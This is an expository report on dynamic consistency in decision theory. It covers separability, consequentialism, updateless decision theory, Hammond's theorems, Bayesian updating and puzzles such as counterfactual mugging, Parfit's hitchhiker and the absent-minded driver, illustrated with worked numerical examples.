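# Dynamic consistency of decision rules, and how counting unrealised branches can preserve it

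## Plans, later choices and what consistency between them means

An agent is dynamically consistent if it ranks a plan best at the outset and still ranks the rest of that plan best at every later point it reaches. Economists and philosophers use dynamic consistency to test rules for choice under uncertainty. A rule that seems sensible for a single decision may still lead an agent to abandon its own plans when it learns something new.

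Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, use the example of a firm that decides on production, then learns whether its unit cost is high or low, and only then chooses its marketing. Before production starts, the firm can write down a marketing decision for each cost level. If the cost turns out high, it can follow the decision it wrote for that case or consider the problem afresh. Some decision rules always lead to the same choice either way, but many do not, often because the earnings the firm could have made at low cost affected its ranking of complete plans but are left out when it considers the problem afresh. One family of repairs keeps those earnings in the calculation. Whether an agent has good reason to count possibilities that it knows are gone has long been disputed.

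### A tree with one draw and one later choice

A smaller example, adapted from *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2010), is enough to introduce the terms. An urn holds 90 balls, each amber, blue or green, and someone draws one. If the ball is green, the agent has nothing to decide and receives a payoff x, which the rules fix in advance at 0 or 1. If the ball is not green, the agent learns only that, and must then bet on amber or on blue. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that measure how much the agent values each outcome.

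| | Amber | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on amber if not green | 1 | 0 | x |
| Bet on blue if not green | 0 | 1 | x |

A decision tree is a diagram of such a problem, with points where the agent chooses and points where chance decides. A branch is one way events can unfold in the tree. Once the agent learns that the ball is not green, the green branch is unrealised. A policy, or plan, is a rule fixed for the whole tree that specifies what the agent does after each possible observation. This tree has one choice point with two options, so it has two policies, which are the two rows of the table.

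The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it makes an observation. If it knows that the urn contains 30 amber, 45 blue and 15 green balls, its prior is 1/3 for amber, 1/2 for blue and 1/6 for green. Updating means revising these probabilities after an observation, normally by conditioning. The agent removes the possibilities that the observation excludes and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. After the observation "not green", the probability of amber is 30/75, or 0.4, and that of blue is 0.6.

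The expected utility of a policy is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Under the prior, the blue policy has expected utility 1/2 + x/6 and the amber policy 1/3 + x/6. For an agent that has since learned "not green", the term x/6 is off-branch expected utility, the part of a policy's expected utility that comes from branches the agent now knows did not occur. Because both policies contain this term, blue has the higher expected utility before the draw whatever the value of x. Blue also has the higher expected utility afterwards, by 0.6 to 0.4, so this agent can ignore the green branch and still follow its plan.

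### Dynamic consistency, consequentialism and separability

For the formal definition, let E be an observation with positive prior probability, and let f and g be two policies with the same payoffs everywhere outside E. Write V(f) for the agent's score for f before the observation and V(f | E) for its score afterwards. The agent is dynamically consistent with respect to E if, for all such f and g,

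V(f) ≥ V(g) exactly when V(f | E) ≥ V(g | E).

If two policies agree outside E, the one the agent ranks higher beforehand must also rank higher after E. The restriction is essential because if the policies also paid differently on green, an agent could properly favour one before the draw for its green payoff and the other once green was ruled out. Siniscalchi states the condition in the opposite direction, from later rankings to earlier ones, which is equivalent for agents that can compare any two policies.

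The definition also assumes that the agent knows what it might learn. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that only the contingencies the agent itself envisages and plans for count. Suppose the agent thinks it may hear "green", "not green" or nothing. Its early choice between an amber and a blue bet then covers two later situations: in one it knows the ball is not green, and in the other it has learned nothing new. It could prefer amber in the first and blue in the second, so its early preference would match one of these later preferences whichever bet it favoured.

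In dynamic choice, consequentialism is the requirement that a choice depend only on what can still happen, and not on branches already ruled out. It is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) formalises it as the requirement that the best choice at a final decision point be the same in every tree in which that point occurs. For the urn, this means that an agent who has learned "not green" must make the same bet whether x was 0 or 1.

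Separability means that the ranking of options on one branch does not depend on what the other branches contain. It applies to the ranking made before the draw, so an agent that ranks the blue policy above the amber one when green pays 0 must also do so when green pays 1. A condition of this kind, known as postulate P2, is central to Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility.

The agent who knew the contents of the urn meets all three conditions, so we need a different agent to show that the conditions are distinct. Suppose the agent knows only that 30 of the 90 balls are amber, and not how the other 60 divide into blue and green. This is ambiguity, uncertainty that an agent represents by a set of probability distributions rather than by one. Suppose also that the agent follows maxmin expected utility, which scores an option by its lowest expected utility over the set, and that it conditions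 every distribution in the set on what it learns. It then scores the two bets as follows.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | amber 1/3, blue 0 | amber 1/3, blue 2/3 |
| After "not green" | amber 1/3, blue 0 | amber 1/3, blue 0 |

The top-right entry differs from the others. When green pays 1, the blue policy wins on blue and green, which together make up 60 balls, so it scores 2/3 however those balls are divided between the two colours. The amber policy wins on amber and green, but in its worst case there are no green balls, so only amber balls win. After "not green", the blue bet no longer has the green payoff to complement it, and it scores 0 in its worst case because the urn may contain no blue balls.

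Dynamic consistency requires the two entries in each column to match, consequentialism the two in the bottom row, and separability the two in the top row. This agent satisfies consequentialism, since x makes no difference to its choice after the draw. It violates separability, and it violates dynamic consistency in the right-hand column.

Another agent with the same scores before the draw could insist on betting blue after "not green" when x was 1, and amber when x was 0. It would be dynamically consistent but would violate consequentialism, because its bet would depend on a payoff it can no longer receive. The agent that knows the urn holds 30 amber and 45 blue balls could miscalculate and give amber a probability of 0.6 after "not green". The value of x would not affect its choice before or after the draw, so it would satisfy separability and consequentialism. It would violate dynamic consistency,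 because it would plan to bet on blue and then prefer amber.

The conditions are still linked. If the entries match down each column and along the bottom row, they must also match along the top row. Sarin and Wakker conclude more generally that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply separability across the branches of the tree. An agent whose ranking before the draw is not separable must therefore give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism. This inference also assumes what Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, call Reduction. Under Reduction, the agent ranks policies as it would rank the lists of payoffs they yield in each state of the world, so the order in which choices and information arrive has no value in itself.

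### Reversed rankings, abandoned plans and sure losses

Writers use "dynamic inconsistency" for several failures that need not occur together. The definition above concerns rankings, so the ambiguity-averse agent with x = 1 fails it by ranking blue over amber before the draw and amber over blue after it, whatever it then does.

Not carrying out a plan is a failure of conduct. A reversed ranking often leads to this failure, but if the agent gave a friend binding instructions before the draw, its plan will be carried out however its ranking changes. An agent can also depart from its plan without any reversal, by forgetting the plan or misreading the betting slip. The literature is divided over whether "dynamic inconsistency" should refer to the failure to carry out a plan or to the reversed ranking. Bradley and Stefánsson call an agent dynamically consistent if at each point of choice it implements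 the plan it chose at the start. They note that Siniscalchi treats consistency as a property of preferences, so in his usage an agent can be dynamically inconsistent and still foresee its own choices perfectly.

A sequence of choices is worse than either if it leaves the agent worse off in every outcome than another sequence it could have chosen. The reversal in the urn example does not do this by itself, because an agent that planned to bet on blue but ends up betting on amber does better than if it had kept to its plan when the ball is amber, and worse when it is blue.

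The reversal leads to a sure loss only if somebody trades with the agent. Suppose that x = 1, that the agent begins with the amber policy, and that a broker will exchange one policy for the other for a fee of 0.1. Before the draw, the agent pays the fee and switches to blue, which raises its score from 1/3 to 2/3. If the ball is not green, the agent pays again to switch back, because amber now scores 1/3 and blue 0. It then holds its original bet and is 0.2 poorer. If the ball is green, the agent receives 1, as it would have without trading, but has paid the first fee. Whatever the colour, it would have done better not to trade. To lose in this way, the agent must reverse its ranking, act on the reversal, and fail to foresee it when paying the first fee.

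The third failure is a much stronger reason than the other two to call an agent irrational. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) discusses a related complaint, that agents without separable preferences end up badly off by their own standards. The paper considers this the most compelling instrumentalist argument for separability, but rejects it.

### Four kinds of agent

An agent's response to a reversal depends on how it relates its present choice to its earlier and later ones. The cases below all concern the ambiguity-averse agent with x = 1.

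A naive agent chooses whatever looks best at each point and assumes that its later choices will follow its present plan. It plans to bet on blue, learns "not green", and then bets on amber instead.

A sophisticated agent plans by forecasting what its later selves will choose. Like the naive agent, it bets on amber at the later choice, but the two differ at an earlier one. In Siniscalchi's full version of the tree, before the draw, the agent can take a safe option that pays 1/2 on amber or blue and x on green. With x = 1, this option scores 1/2. The naive agent expects to follow the blue policy, which scores 2/3, so it turns the safe option down. It ends up with the amber policy, which scored 1/3 at the outset. The sophisticated agent knows that it would bet on amber, so it compares 1/2 with 1/3 and takes the safe option. It would still prefer to commit to the blue policy if it could.

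A resolute agent carries out the plan it adopted earlier, even when another option would score higher if the agent evaluated its options afresh. For example, if it planned to bet on blue, it still does so when amber now scores higher.

An updateless agent chooses the whole policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and follows it, instead of choosing again after updating its beliefs. This definition assumes a single prior. If the agent ranks whole policies by their maxmin scores instead, betting on blue scores 2/3 and the alternative scores 1/3, so the agent bets on blue.

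Resolute and updateless agents make the same bet here for different reasons. The resolute agent needs an earlier plan to follow. An updateless agent that first thinks about the problem after hearing "not green" can still work out which policy scores best under the prior, and follow it. In the urn with 30 amber, 45 blue and 15 green balls, all four agents bet on blue if they calculate correctly.

### Where the question arose

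The modern discussion begins with Strotz (1955). *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* considers a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives each future date a weight that depends on its distance from the present. As time passes the weights shift, and the person will generally want to revise the plan even though every expectation has come true. The exception is discounting at a constant rate, under which the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. The problem involves no chance, so there are no unrealised branches, and the conflict comes only from the passage of time. Strotz called the person who overlooks the problem a "spendthrift". A person who sees it can precommit, by removing future options or attaching a penalty to them, or can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". This second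 strategy, consistent planning, is the origin of the sophisticated agent.

Unrealised branches became a central issue in the 1980s, when economists developed alternatives to expected utility to accommodate choices that people actually make. Critics objected that anyone who followed such a rule would be open to "making book against themselves", that is, to a sure loss. In Gul and Lantto's restatement of a theorem by Peter Hammond, an agent must be an expected-utility maximiser if it is consequentialist and its strategies in every tree maximise one continuous ranking of lotteries that favours better prospects. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied that consequentialism is a dynamic version of separability, so the objection assumes what these agents reject. Gul and Lantto found the reply compelling and looked for weaker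 conditions that would still rule out some of the alternatives.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, came out of a separate discussion among people who mostly took expected utility for granted. They discussed puzzles in which an agent maximises expected utility and updates correctly, but still departs from the policy it would have chosen in advance, because a predictor rewards it on one branch for what it would do on another.

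## When expected-utility maximisation is consistent over time

In most decision trees, an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning still wants to follow its original best plan after each observation. The puzzles that led to updateless decision theory are exceptions. The proof of consistency is short, and if any of its assumptions fails, the agent's later choices can differ from its plan.

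### Why the off-branch term cancels

Let P be the agent's prior, u its utility function and f(s) the outcome of policy f in state s. The expected utility of f is the sum of P(s) × u(f(s)) over all states. If the agent will learn whether an event E has occurred, it can divide this sum into the states inside E and the states outside it:

EU(f) = P(E) × EU(f | E) + P(not-E) × EU(f | not-E).

Here EU(f | E) is the expected utility of f under the conditional probabilities P(s)/P(E). For an agent that has learned E, the term with P(not-E) is off-branch expected utility.

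Now let g be a policy that differs from f only in what the agent does after learning E. The two policies pay the same outside E, so their off-branch terms are equal and cancel on subtraction:

EU(f) − EU(g) = P(E) × [EU(f | E) − EU(g | E)].

Since P(E) is positive, the two differences have the same sign. The agent therefore ranks f above g before learning E exactly when it does so afterwards, as dynamic consistency requires.

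Suppose the firm that learns its unit cost before choosing its marketing faces these utilities:

| | High cost, strong demand | High cost, weak demand | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| National campaign if cost is high | 10 | −5 | 20 |
| Local campaign if cost is high | 4 | 1 | 20 |

Before it knows its cost, the firm scores the national policy at 15.25 and the local policy at 15.55. If the cost turns out high, the probability of strong demand becomes 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. The national campaign is then worth 1.0 and the local one 2.2. The local campaign's lead is 0.30 beforehand and 1.20 afterwards, and the first figure is the second multiplied by 0.25, the probability of high cost. If the low-cost branch paid 2,000 instead of 20, both initial scores would rise by 1,485 and the gap would still be 0.30.

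The result extends to whole trees. If the agent will learn which of several events E₁, E₂, … has occurred, the expected utility of a policy f is the sum of P(Eᵢ) × EU(f | Eᵢ) over those events. Each later choice affects only one term, so the agent maximises the sum by maximising each term separately. The same holds with more stages, because conditioning on E and later on F gives the same probabilities as conditioning on both at once. This is why the naive, sophisticated, resolute and updateless agents all bet on blue when they knew the contents of the urn.

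### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on six conditions.

- The agent has the same utility function before and after the observation.
- The score of a policy is a probability-weighted sum of utilities. Maxmin expected utility and many other rules for risk and ambiguity do not divide into separate terms for E and not-E.
- The choice made on E changes neither the probabilities of the branches nor the payoffs outside E. If it did, the off-branch terms of f and g could differ, as they do when a predictor responds to what the agent would do.
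- The agent remembers enough to know where it is in the tree. An agent that forgets may have to make one choice for two points that it cannot tell apart.
- The agent updates by conditioning.
- E has positive prior probability.

A mistake in updating is enough to produce a reversal. If the firm responded to the news of high cost by setting the probability of strong demand at 0.6, the national campaign would score 4.0 and the local one 2.8, and the firm would abandon its plan. If P(E) were zero, the right-hand side of the last equation would also be zero, so the two policies would tie beforehand no matter how much better one of them was after E.

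How an agent represents its plans can affect whether branch probabilities stay fixed. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent ranks propositions by how welcome the news of their truth would be. *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice* (Huttegger and Rothfus, 2021) discusses a version in which a plan is the proposition that one of its possible end results occurs. Suppose one plan ends in A, worth 0, or B, worth 8, depending on an event outside the agent's control. A second plan ends in C, worth 1, or D, worth 9, so it is better by 1 whichever way the event goes. But if the news "A or B" makes B 90 per cent likely, and the news "C or D" makes C 90 per cent likely, the first plan scores 7.2 and the second 1.8. The agent chooses the first plan and then wants to depart from it at either later choice. The cancellation fails because the event has different probabilities in the two calculations.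 Huttegger and Rothfus get a better result when they treat a plan as a set of indicative conditionals, such as "if this happens, I do that".

The proof also assumes a fixed decision tree. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) considers agents whose trees leave out things that matter. For example, a public agency may plan to deepen a village well and then realise that this could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. It now has a different tree to analyse, with new options such as a groundwater survey. Changing its plan would not conflict with the cancellation result, because its original policy contained no instruction for what it has discovered. Nor would the change be dynamically inconsistent, since that term applies only to changes of plan when nothing unforeseen has happened.

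### Discounting and changing tastes

Stable utility is the easiest condition to break, and it can fail even without uncertainty. Suppose an agent values a payment at its amount divided by (1 + weeks of delay). It compares 100 with 150 a week later, first ten weeks before the earlier payment is due and again when it is due.

| | 100 at week 10 | 150 at week 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at week 0 | 100/11 ≈ 9.1 | 150/12 = 12.5 |
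| Value at week 10 | 100/1 = 100 | 150/2 = 75 |

At week 0 the agent plans to wait for the 150, but at week 10 it takes the 100. The ranking changes at week 9, when the agent values each payment at 50. The agent learns nothing new between week 0 and week 10.

Exponential discounting avoids the reversal. The agent multiplies the value of a payment by a fixed factor δ for each week of delay, so with t weeks until the earlier payment, it compares 100 × δᵗ with 150 × δᵗ⁺¹. The second value is 1.5 × δ times the first for any t, so the agent's preference doesn't depend on t. With δ = 0.9 it always prefers the 150, and with δ = 0.6 it always prefers the 100.

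The same arithmetic applies to Strotz's consumer, who spreads a fixed stock over several dates. Suppose there are 110 units and three dates, and the utility of consumption is its logarithm, so the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights on the dates. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the consumer plans to use 60 units, then 30, then 20. At the second date, 50 units remain and the weights on the remaining dates are 1 and 1/2, so the consumer now wants to use about 33 units and leave 17. With exponential weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the consumer would plan to divide a stock of 70 units into 40, 20 and 10, and at the second date would still divide the remaining 30 units into 20 and 10.

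Neither example contains an unrealised branch, and adding one and counting its value would not restore the plan. Suppose a coin toss at week 10 decides whether the agent gets to choose between the two payments or receives 40. At week 0, the agent scores taking the 100 at about 6.4 and waiting at about 8.1, so it plans to wait. At week 10, after learning that it may choose, it could still count the lost chance of 40 and score the whole policies again. Taking the 100 would now score 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70, and waiting would score 57.5. The lost branch adds 20 to both scores, so the agent still prefers to take the 100.

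To stick to the plan, the agent must either keep using its old weights or prevent its later self from choosing. Odysseus did the latter when he had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the Sirens. Hammond notes that Strotz and several later writers treated the story as a case of changing tastes.

### From consistent choice to expected utility

The cancellation proof shows that expected-utility maximisation is dynamically consistent under certain conditions. Other results derive parts of expected-utility theory from consistent choice.

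Savage's sure-thing principle is an early source for arguments that expected-utility maximisation is consistent over time. *The sure-thing principle* (Savage 2012) reprints his example of a businessman who is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican candidate would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would. He concludes that he should buy without knowing who will win. An expected-utility maximiser reasons in the same way, because if buying has the higher conditional value in both cases, it also has the higher probability-weighted sum.

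The sure-thing principle is distinct from Savage's postulate P2, the separability condition, though writers often equate the two. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) explain in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage introduced the principle informally to motivate both P2 and another postulate, P3, which concerns whether outcomes keep their ranking from one state to another. They show that P2 and P3 strengthen the same basic dominance axiom in different ways. An agent can therefore accept the basic axiom but reject separability.

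P2 matters for later choice because it makes a preference "given E" well defined. To find this preference, the agent assigns two policies the same payoffs outside E and compares them under its prior ranking. P2 guarantees that the choice of these shared payoffs does not affect the comparison. An agent whose later choices follow these conditional preferences is dynamically consistent by construction. Without P2, the payoffs outside E can affect the comparison, as the green payoff did in the ambiguous urn, and Siniscalchi traces violations of dynamic consistency to this failure.

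Peter Hammond's theorem of 1988 starts from behaviour in decision trees and derives the preferences behind it. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates it for trees in which every chance event has a known probability. The theorem has three main premises:

- Unrestricted domain: the agent's rule of behaviour covers every finite tree that one can construct from a given set of consequences.
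- Consistency: the agent behaves in the same way at a decision point whether that point lies inside a larger tree or starts a tree of its own.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same probability distributions over consequences available, the agent's behaviour leads to the same distributions in both.

Hammond defines these terms differently from this report. His "consistency" is close to what this report calls consequentialism, since the agent ignores everything outside the remaining tree. His "consequentialism" includes Reduction and serves as the dynamic consistency condition, because it requires step-by-step choice to lead to the same result as a single choice among complete plans.

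The premises rule out cyclic choices. Suppose an agent chooses a over b, b over c and c over a when offered pairs, and chooses a when offered all three. Suppose it then faces a decision tree in which it can either take b or go on to choose between a and c. All three outcomes are available, so consequentialism requires it to end up with a. But at the choice between a and c it takes c, as it would if that choice stood alone. Similar trees produce the same contradiction if it chooses b or c from all three. Hammond uses arguments of this kind to derive a complete and transitive ranking.

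The premises also imply the independence axiom, the counterpart of separability for known probabilities. Let p, q and r be lotteries. In one tree, the agent receives r with probability 1 − α and otherwise chooses between p and q. In another, it chooses at the start between a compound lottery that gives p with probability α and otherwise r, and one that gives q with probability α and otherwise r. Both trees offer the same distributions, so the agent must end up with the same one in each. If it reaches the choice in the first tree, it chooses as it would between p and q alone. Its ranking of p and q therefore determines its ranking of the compound lotteries, whatever r is.

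An agent whose complete ranking satisfies independence may still not maximise expected utility. Hammond describes an agent that prefers the lottery with the higher probability of its favourite outcome, and considers the second-best outcome only to break ties. For this agent, an extra one-in-a-million chance of the favourite outweighs any change in the probabilities of the other outcomes. No utility function represents its preferences, although its behaviour satisfies all three premises. Hammond excludes such cases with a fourth premise, continuity, which prevents acceptable choices from changing abruptly as probabilities vary. With continuity, the agent must maximise expected utility.

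Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, extends the argument to events without known probabilities. He starts with the agent's preferences between pairs of prospects, given each possible event. He calls these preferences "prerational" if some rule of behaviour for all finite trees always avoids outcomes that the agent could predict regretting. He illustrates such regret with Savage's story of a man tempted to add a $93.85 radio to a new car because the amount looks trifling beside the car's price. The man then realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

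Preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a version of the sure-thing principle for separate events. To obtain subjective expected utility, Hammond adds continuity and conditions that make consequences comparable across states. He also requires every branch to have positive probability, because otherwise the theory would trivially imply that no consequence is regrettable.

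The ambiguity-averse agent facing the urn with x = 1 fails this test because it ends up with the amber policy if it chooses after the draw and the blue policy if it chooses before it.

The theorem's persuasiveness depends largely on the consequentialist premise, because the consistency premise requires very little. In 1992, Hammond called it "almost tautological", arguing that an agent at a decision point really faces only the tree ahead. In the later work, Hammond allows agents to revise their plans at every point and considers only what they do there. Their actual behaviour is then consistent by construction, even where their plans are not. Critics who want unrealised branches to count therefore dispute the claim that only the remaining tree matters.

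Weaker forms of consistency support weaker conclusions. To allow for incomplete preferences, Huttegger and Rothfus require only that a plan acceptable at the start remain acceptable later. A two-way requirement would add that every plan acceptable later was acceptable at the start. For example, an agent that cannot compare α with β might have to either take α now or choose later between β and a slightly worse version of α. At first, it rejects the plan of waiting and then taking the worse version, because α itself is better. Once it has waited, the worse version is acceptable, because the agent cannot rank it against β. This agent violates the two-way requirement but satisfies the weaker one.

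*Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* reconsiders Hammond's argument and proposes another weaker notion of dynamic consistency, which does not imply the full sure-thing principle. This notion allows some alternatives to expected utility, but it generally still excludes the ambiguity aversion that people show in urn experiments. Models with several probability distributions do satisfy it when new information only makes the agent's knowledge more precise, for example when the agent learns more about the proportions of the colours in the urn.

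### What consistency requires of beliefs

Other results concern how an agent that maximises expected utility both before and after an observation must update to be dynamically consistent. Under the firm's prior, the odds of strong against weak demand are 2 to 3 if the cost is high. Suppose that after learning that the cost is high, the firm uses odds of 3 to 2 instead. Consider a bet that wins 1 if cost is high and demand strong, loses 1 if cost is high and demand weak, and is void if cost is low. Beforehand, the firm values the bet at 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 and rejects it. After learning that the cost is high, it values the bet at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and accepts it. Any other departure from the prior odds produces the same reversal for some stakes, so conditioning is the only way of updating that prevents it for every bet.

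*Conservative Updating* (2021) states the general result and credits it to a 2002 paper by Paolo Ghirardato. An agent with subjective expected-utility preferences at each point uses Bayesian updating if and only if it satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. *Inertial Updating* (2023) obtains a similar result for events with positive prior probability. Dynamic consistency places no restriction on beliefs after an event the agent gave probability zero, which the paper describes as a major drawback of the standard model.

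An agent can be dynamically consistent and still misjudge its evidence. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that agents who receive signals are dynamically consistent if and only if they update by Bayes' rule on some view, correct or not, of how the signals arise. Suppose an agent gives a machine a 50 per cent chance of being faulty and consults a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. If it moves to 60 per cent after a bad result and 40 per cent after a good one, it responds too little to the evidence. It is still consistent, because it behaves like a Bayesian who thinks the test is right 60 per cent of the time. An agent that moved to 60 per cent after either result would be inconsistent, because no view of the test could make its later probabilities average 50 per cent.

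Catonini and Lanzani (2025), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, reach a parallel conclusion about sure losses. They consider sets of bets, one for each point at which the agent learns something, that together can lose the agent money but never earn it any. An agent never accepts such a set if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule whenever possible, even if it is wrong about how likely the evidence was. Such errors can still cost it money on average.

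In their example, Larry takes the first bus that arrives to one of three places where there may be fireworks: a square, a marina or a park. If he finds none at the marina, he thinks the square more likely than the park, and accepts a bet that wins 9 if the fireworks are at the square and loses 10 if they are at the park. At the park he thinks the marina more likely than the square, and at the square he thinks the park more likely than the marina, and he bets on the same terms each time. Wherever the fireworks are, he is equally likely to end up at either of the two wrong places. He wins 9 at one and loses 10 at the other, so he loses 0.5 on average when he misses the display. The beliefs he would form at the three places are inconsistent with one another, although he holds only one of them on any evening.

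### Consequences in dynamic games

Hammond's argument concerns a single agent facing chance. In a dynamic game, where players move in turn, a player is also uncertain about what the other players would do. Game theorists usually assign a utility to each way the game can end and assume that players maximise expected utility. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, asks whether this assumption follows from the idea that players care only about consequences. He formalises the idea as the condition that a player's ranking of two strategies may depend only on the probability distributions over consequences they produce, given the player's beliefs about the others.

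Perea finds that players who maximise expected utility over consequences always satisfy this condition, but that players can also satisfy it without maximising expected utility in this way. His example is a game with three players who do not fully observe past moves. Under the condition, a player's strength of preference for consequence x over y plus that for y over z need not equal the strength for x over z. The two would be equal if the player's preferences came from utilities attached to the consequences.

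The two ideas coincide if the player has only two strategies, if everyone observes all past moves, or if there are two players who remember their own moves and what they knew. This result also assumes that the player's preferences have an expected-utility representation and that no strategy is weakly dominated (never better than another and sometimes worse). The representation may assign utilities to combinations of the players' strategies rather than to the consequences themselves.

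The requirement to ignore unrealised branches restricts choices only once we fix what counts as a consequence. Perea imagines a man who has decided to leave an argument with his friend Barbara, and who would slam the door only if she would have started shouting had he stayed. He violates consequentialism if consequences include only the moves people actually make, because his choice depends on something that will not happen, but he satisfies it if consequences also include what Barbara would have done. Hammond accepts such extensions, but concedes that consequentialism becomes a tautology if the set of consequences can grow to include anything that matters.

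## Where expected-utility maximisers reverse their plans

An agent with stable utilities that updates by conditioning can still abandon its own best policy if a predictor responds to what the agent would do, or if the agent forgets where it is in the decision tree.

### Counterfactual mugging

The post *Counterfactual Mugging* describes the puzzle of that name, in which a predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega is honest, and it can work out what the agent would have done on tails even when the coin lands heads. The coin has landed tails, Omega asks for the money, and nothing else depends on the agent's answer.

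If dollars measure utility, the two policies compare as follows.

| | Tails | Heads | Expected utility before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy by a wide margin. Once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, it gives heads a probability of zero, so paying scores −100 and refusing scores 0. Its ranking has reversed, even though its utility function is the same and it updated correctly on a true report.

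The cancellation proof fails here because of its third condition, that a choice made after an event leaves the payoffs elsewhere as they are. The two policies differ only in what the agent does after tails, but Omega makes them pay differently on heads as well:

EU(pay) − EU(refuse) = 0.5 × (−100 − 0) + 0.5 × (10,000 − 0) = 4,950.

In an ordinary tree the second term would be zero, so the agent would plan to refuse and then do so.

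Omega need not be a perfect predictor. If it predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability r, the policy of paying has an expected value of 5,000r − 50 and refusing has an expected value of 5,000(1 − r). Paying is better whenever r is above 0.505, so a predictor only slightly more reliable than a coin toss would produce the reversal.

In the original story, the agent hears the terms only after the coin has landed. It has made no plan, so a resolute agent would have nothing to carry out. Its present ranking of the options conflicts with the one it would have had if it had known the terms but not the result. If Omega explained the terms before the toss, the agent would plan to pay, but would want to abandon the plan on seeing tails.

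Counting a lost branch restores the agent's plan in counterfactual mugging, although it did not when an agent's discounting made it take an early payment. An agent that has seen tails but still gives heads its prior weight values paying at 4,950 and refusing at 0, which is why updateless decision theory recommends paying.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In counterfactual mugging, the agent is asked to give up money for a benefit it can no longer receive. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent has already received the benefit when it decides whether to pay. It is stranded in the desert without cash and will die unless a passing driver takes it to the city. The driver is selfish but an excellent judge of character. He will give the agent a lift only if he predicts that it will withdraw money in the city and pay him, and he cannot force it to pay once they arrive.

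Let dying in the desert be worth 0, reaching the city 1,000, and the payment a loss of 10. If the driver is never wrong, a policy of paying is worth 990 and a policy of refusing is worth 0. But once the agent is in the city, it gets 990 if it pays and 1,000 if it refuses.

The hitchhiker's reversal has a slightly different source. In counterfactual mugging, the choice after tails changed a payoff on the heads branch but not the probability of heads. The hitchhiker's choice in the city changes the probability of reaching the city, while being left in the desert is worth 0 under either policy.

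Causal and evidential decision theory differ mainly in how they treat this dependence. Causal decision theory scores an act by what it would cause, holding fixed the probability of everything the act cannot influence. Evidential decision theory scores an act by its expected utility conditional on the agent's performing it, so it also counts what the act indicates about things the act does not cause.

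Once the agent is in the city, both theories recommend refusing to pay. Paying cannot cause a lift that has already happened, so a causal agent counts only the loss of 10. An evidential agent already knows that the driver picked it up, so paying gives it no further evidence that the driver predicted it would pay.

In the desert, an agent following either theory would bind itself to pay if it could, for example by signing a contract with a heavy penalty for not paying. The contract comes before the driver's prediction and influences it, so even a causal agent counts this effect and would pay any price below 990 for the contract. Without such a device, the agent can only intend to pay. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will refuse once it is in the city, and the driver foresees this too and drives on without it.

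The theories disagree if the agent has to act after the prediction but before learning what it was. Suppose the driver decides where to go, blindfolds the hitchhiker, and asks it to authorise a payment that he can collect only in the city. An evidential agent authorises it, because agents who do can expect 990 and those who refuse can expect 0. A causal agent treats the destination as settled. If q is its probability that the car is going to the city, authorising has an expected utility of 990q and refusing 1,000q, so it refuses.

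A causal agent therefore abandons the best policy as soon as its choice can no longer influence the prediction, and an evidential agent does so once it knows the result. The same happens in counterfactual mugging, where both theories recommend refusing to pay after tails. If Omega made its prediction first and then asked for a decision before the toss, the evidential agent would agree to pay on tails, for an expected gain of 4,950. The causal agent would expect agreeing to bring only an even chance of losing 100.

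The hitchhiker case is the more persuasive argument for paying, because the people who would pay are the ones who survive. In counterfactual mugging, anyone who pays after tails ends up with $100 less than someone who refuses, and the compensating gain is on a branch that did not occur.

### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can cause a reversal even without a predictor. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second highway exit takes him home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this when he plans, so his plan must treat both exits the same way.

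If he cannot randomise, he has two plans. Leaving at an exit means leaving at the first one, for 0, and continuing means the motel, for 1. He does better if he can leave the matter to chance at each exit. Let p be the probability that he continues. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this function is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, and its value is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. A fair coin would give him 1.25. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with showing that randomising at the point of choice can beat every fixed plan only in problems of this kind, where an agent can pass through two indistinguishable points on one journey.

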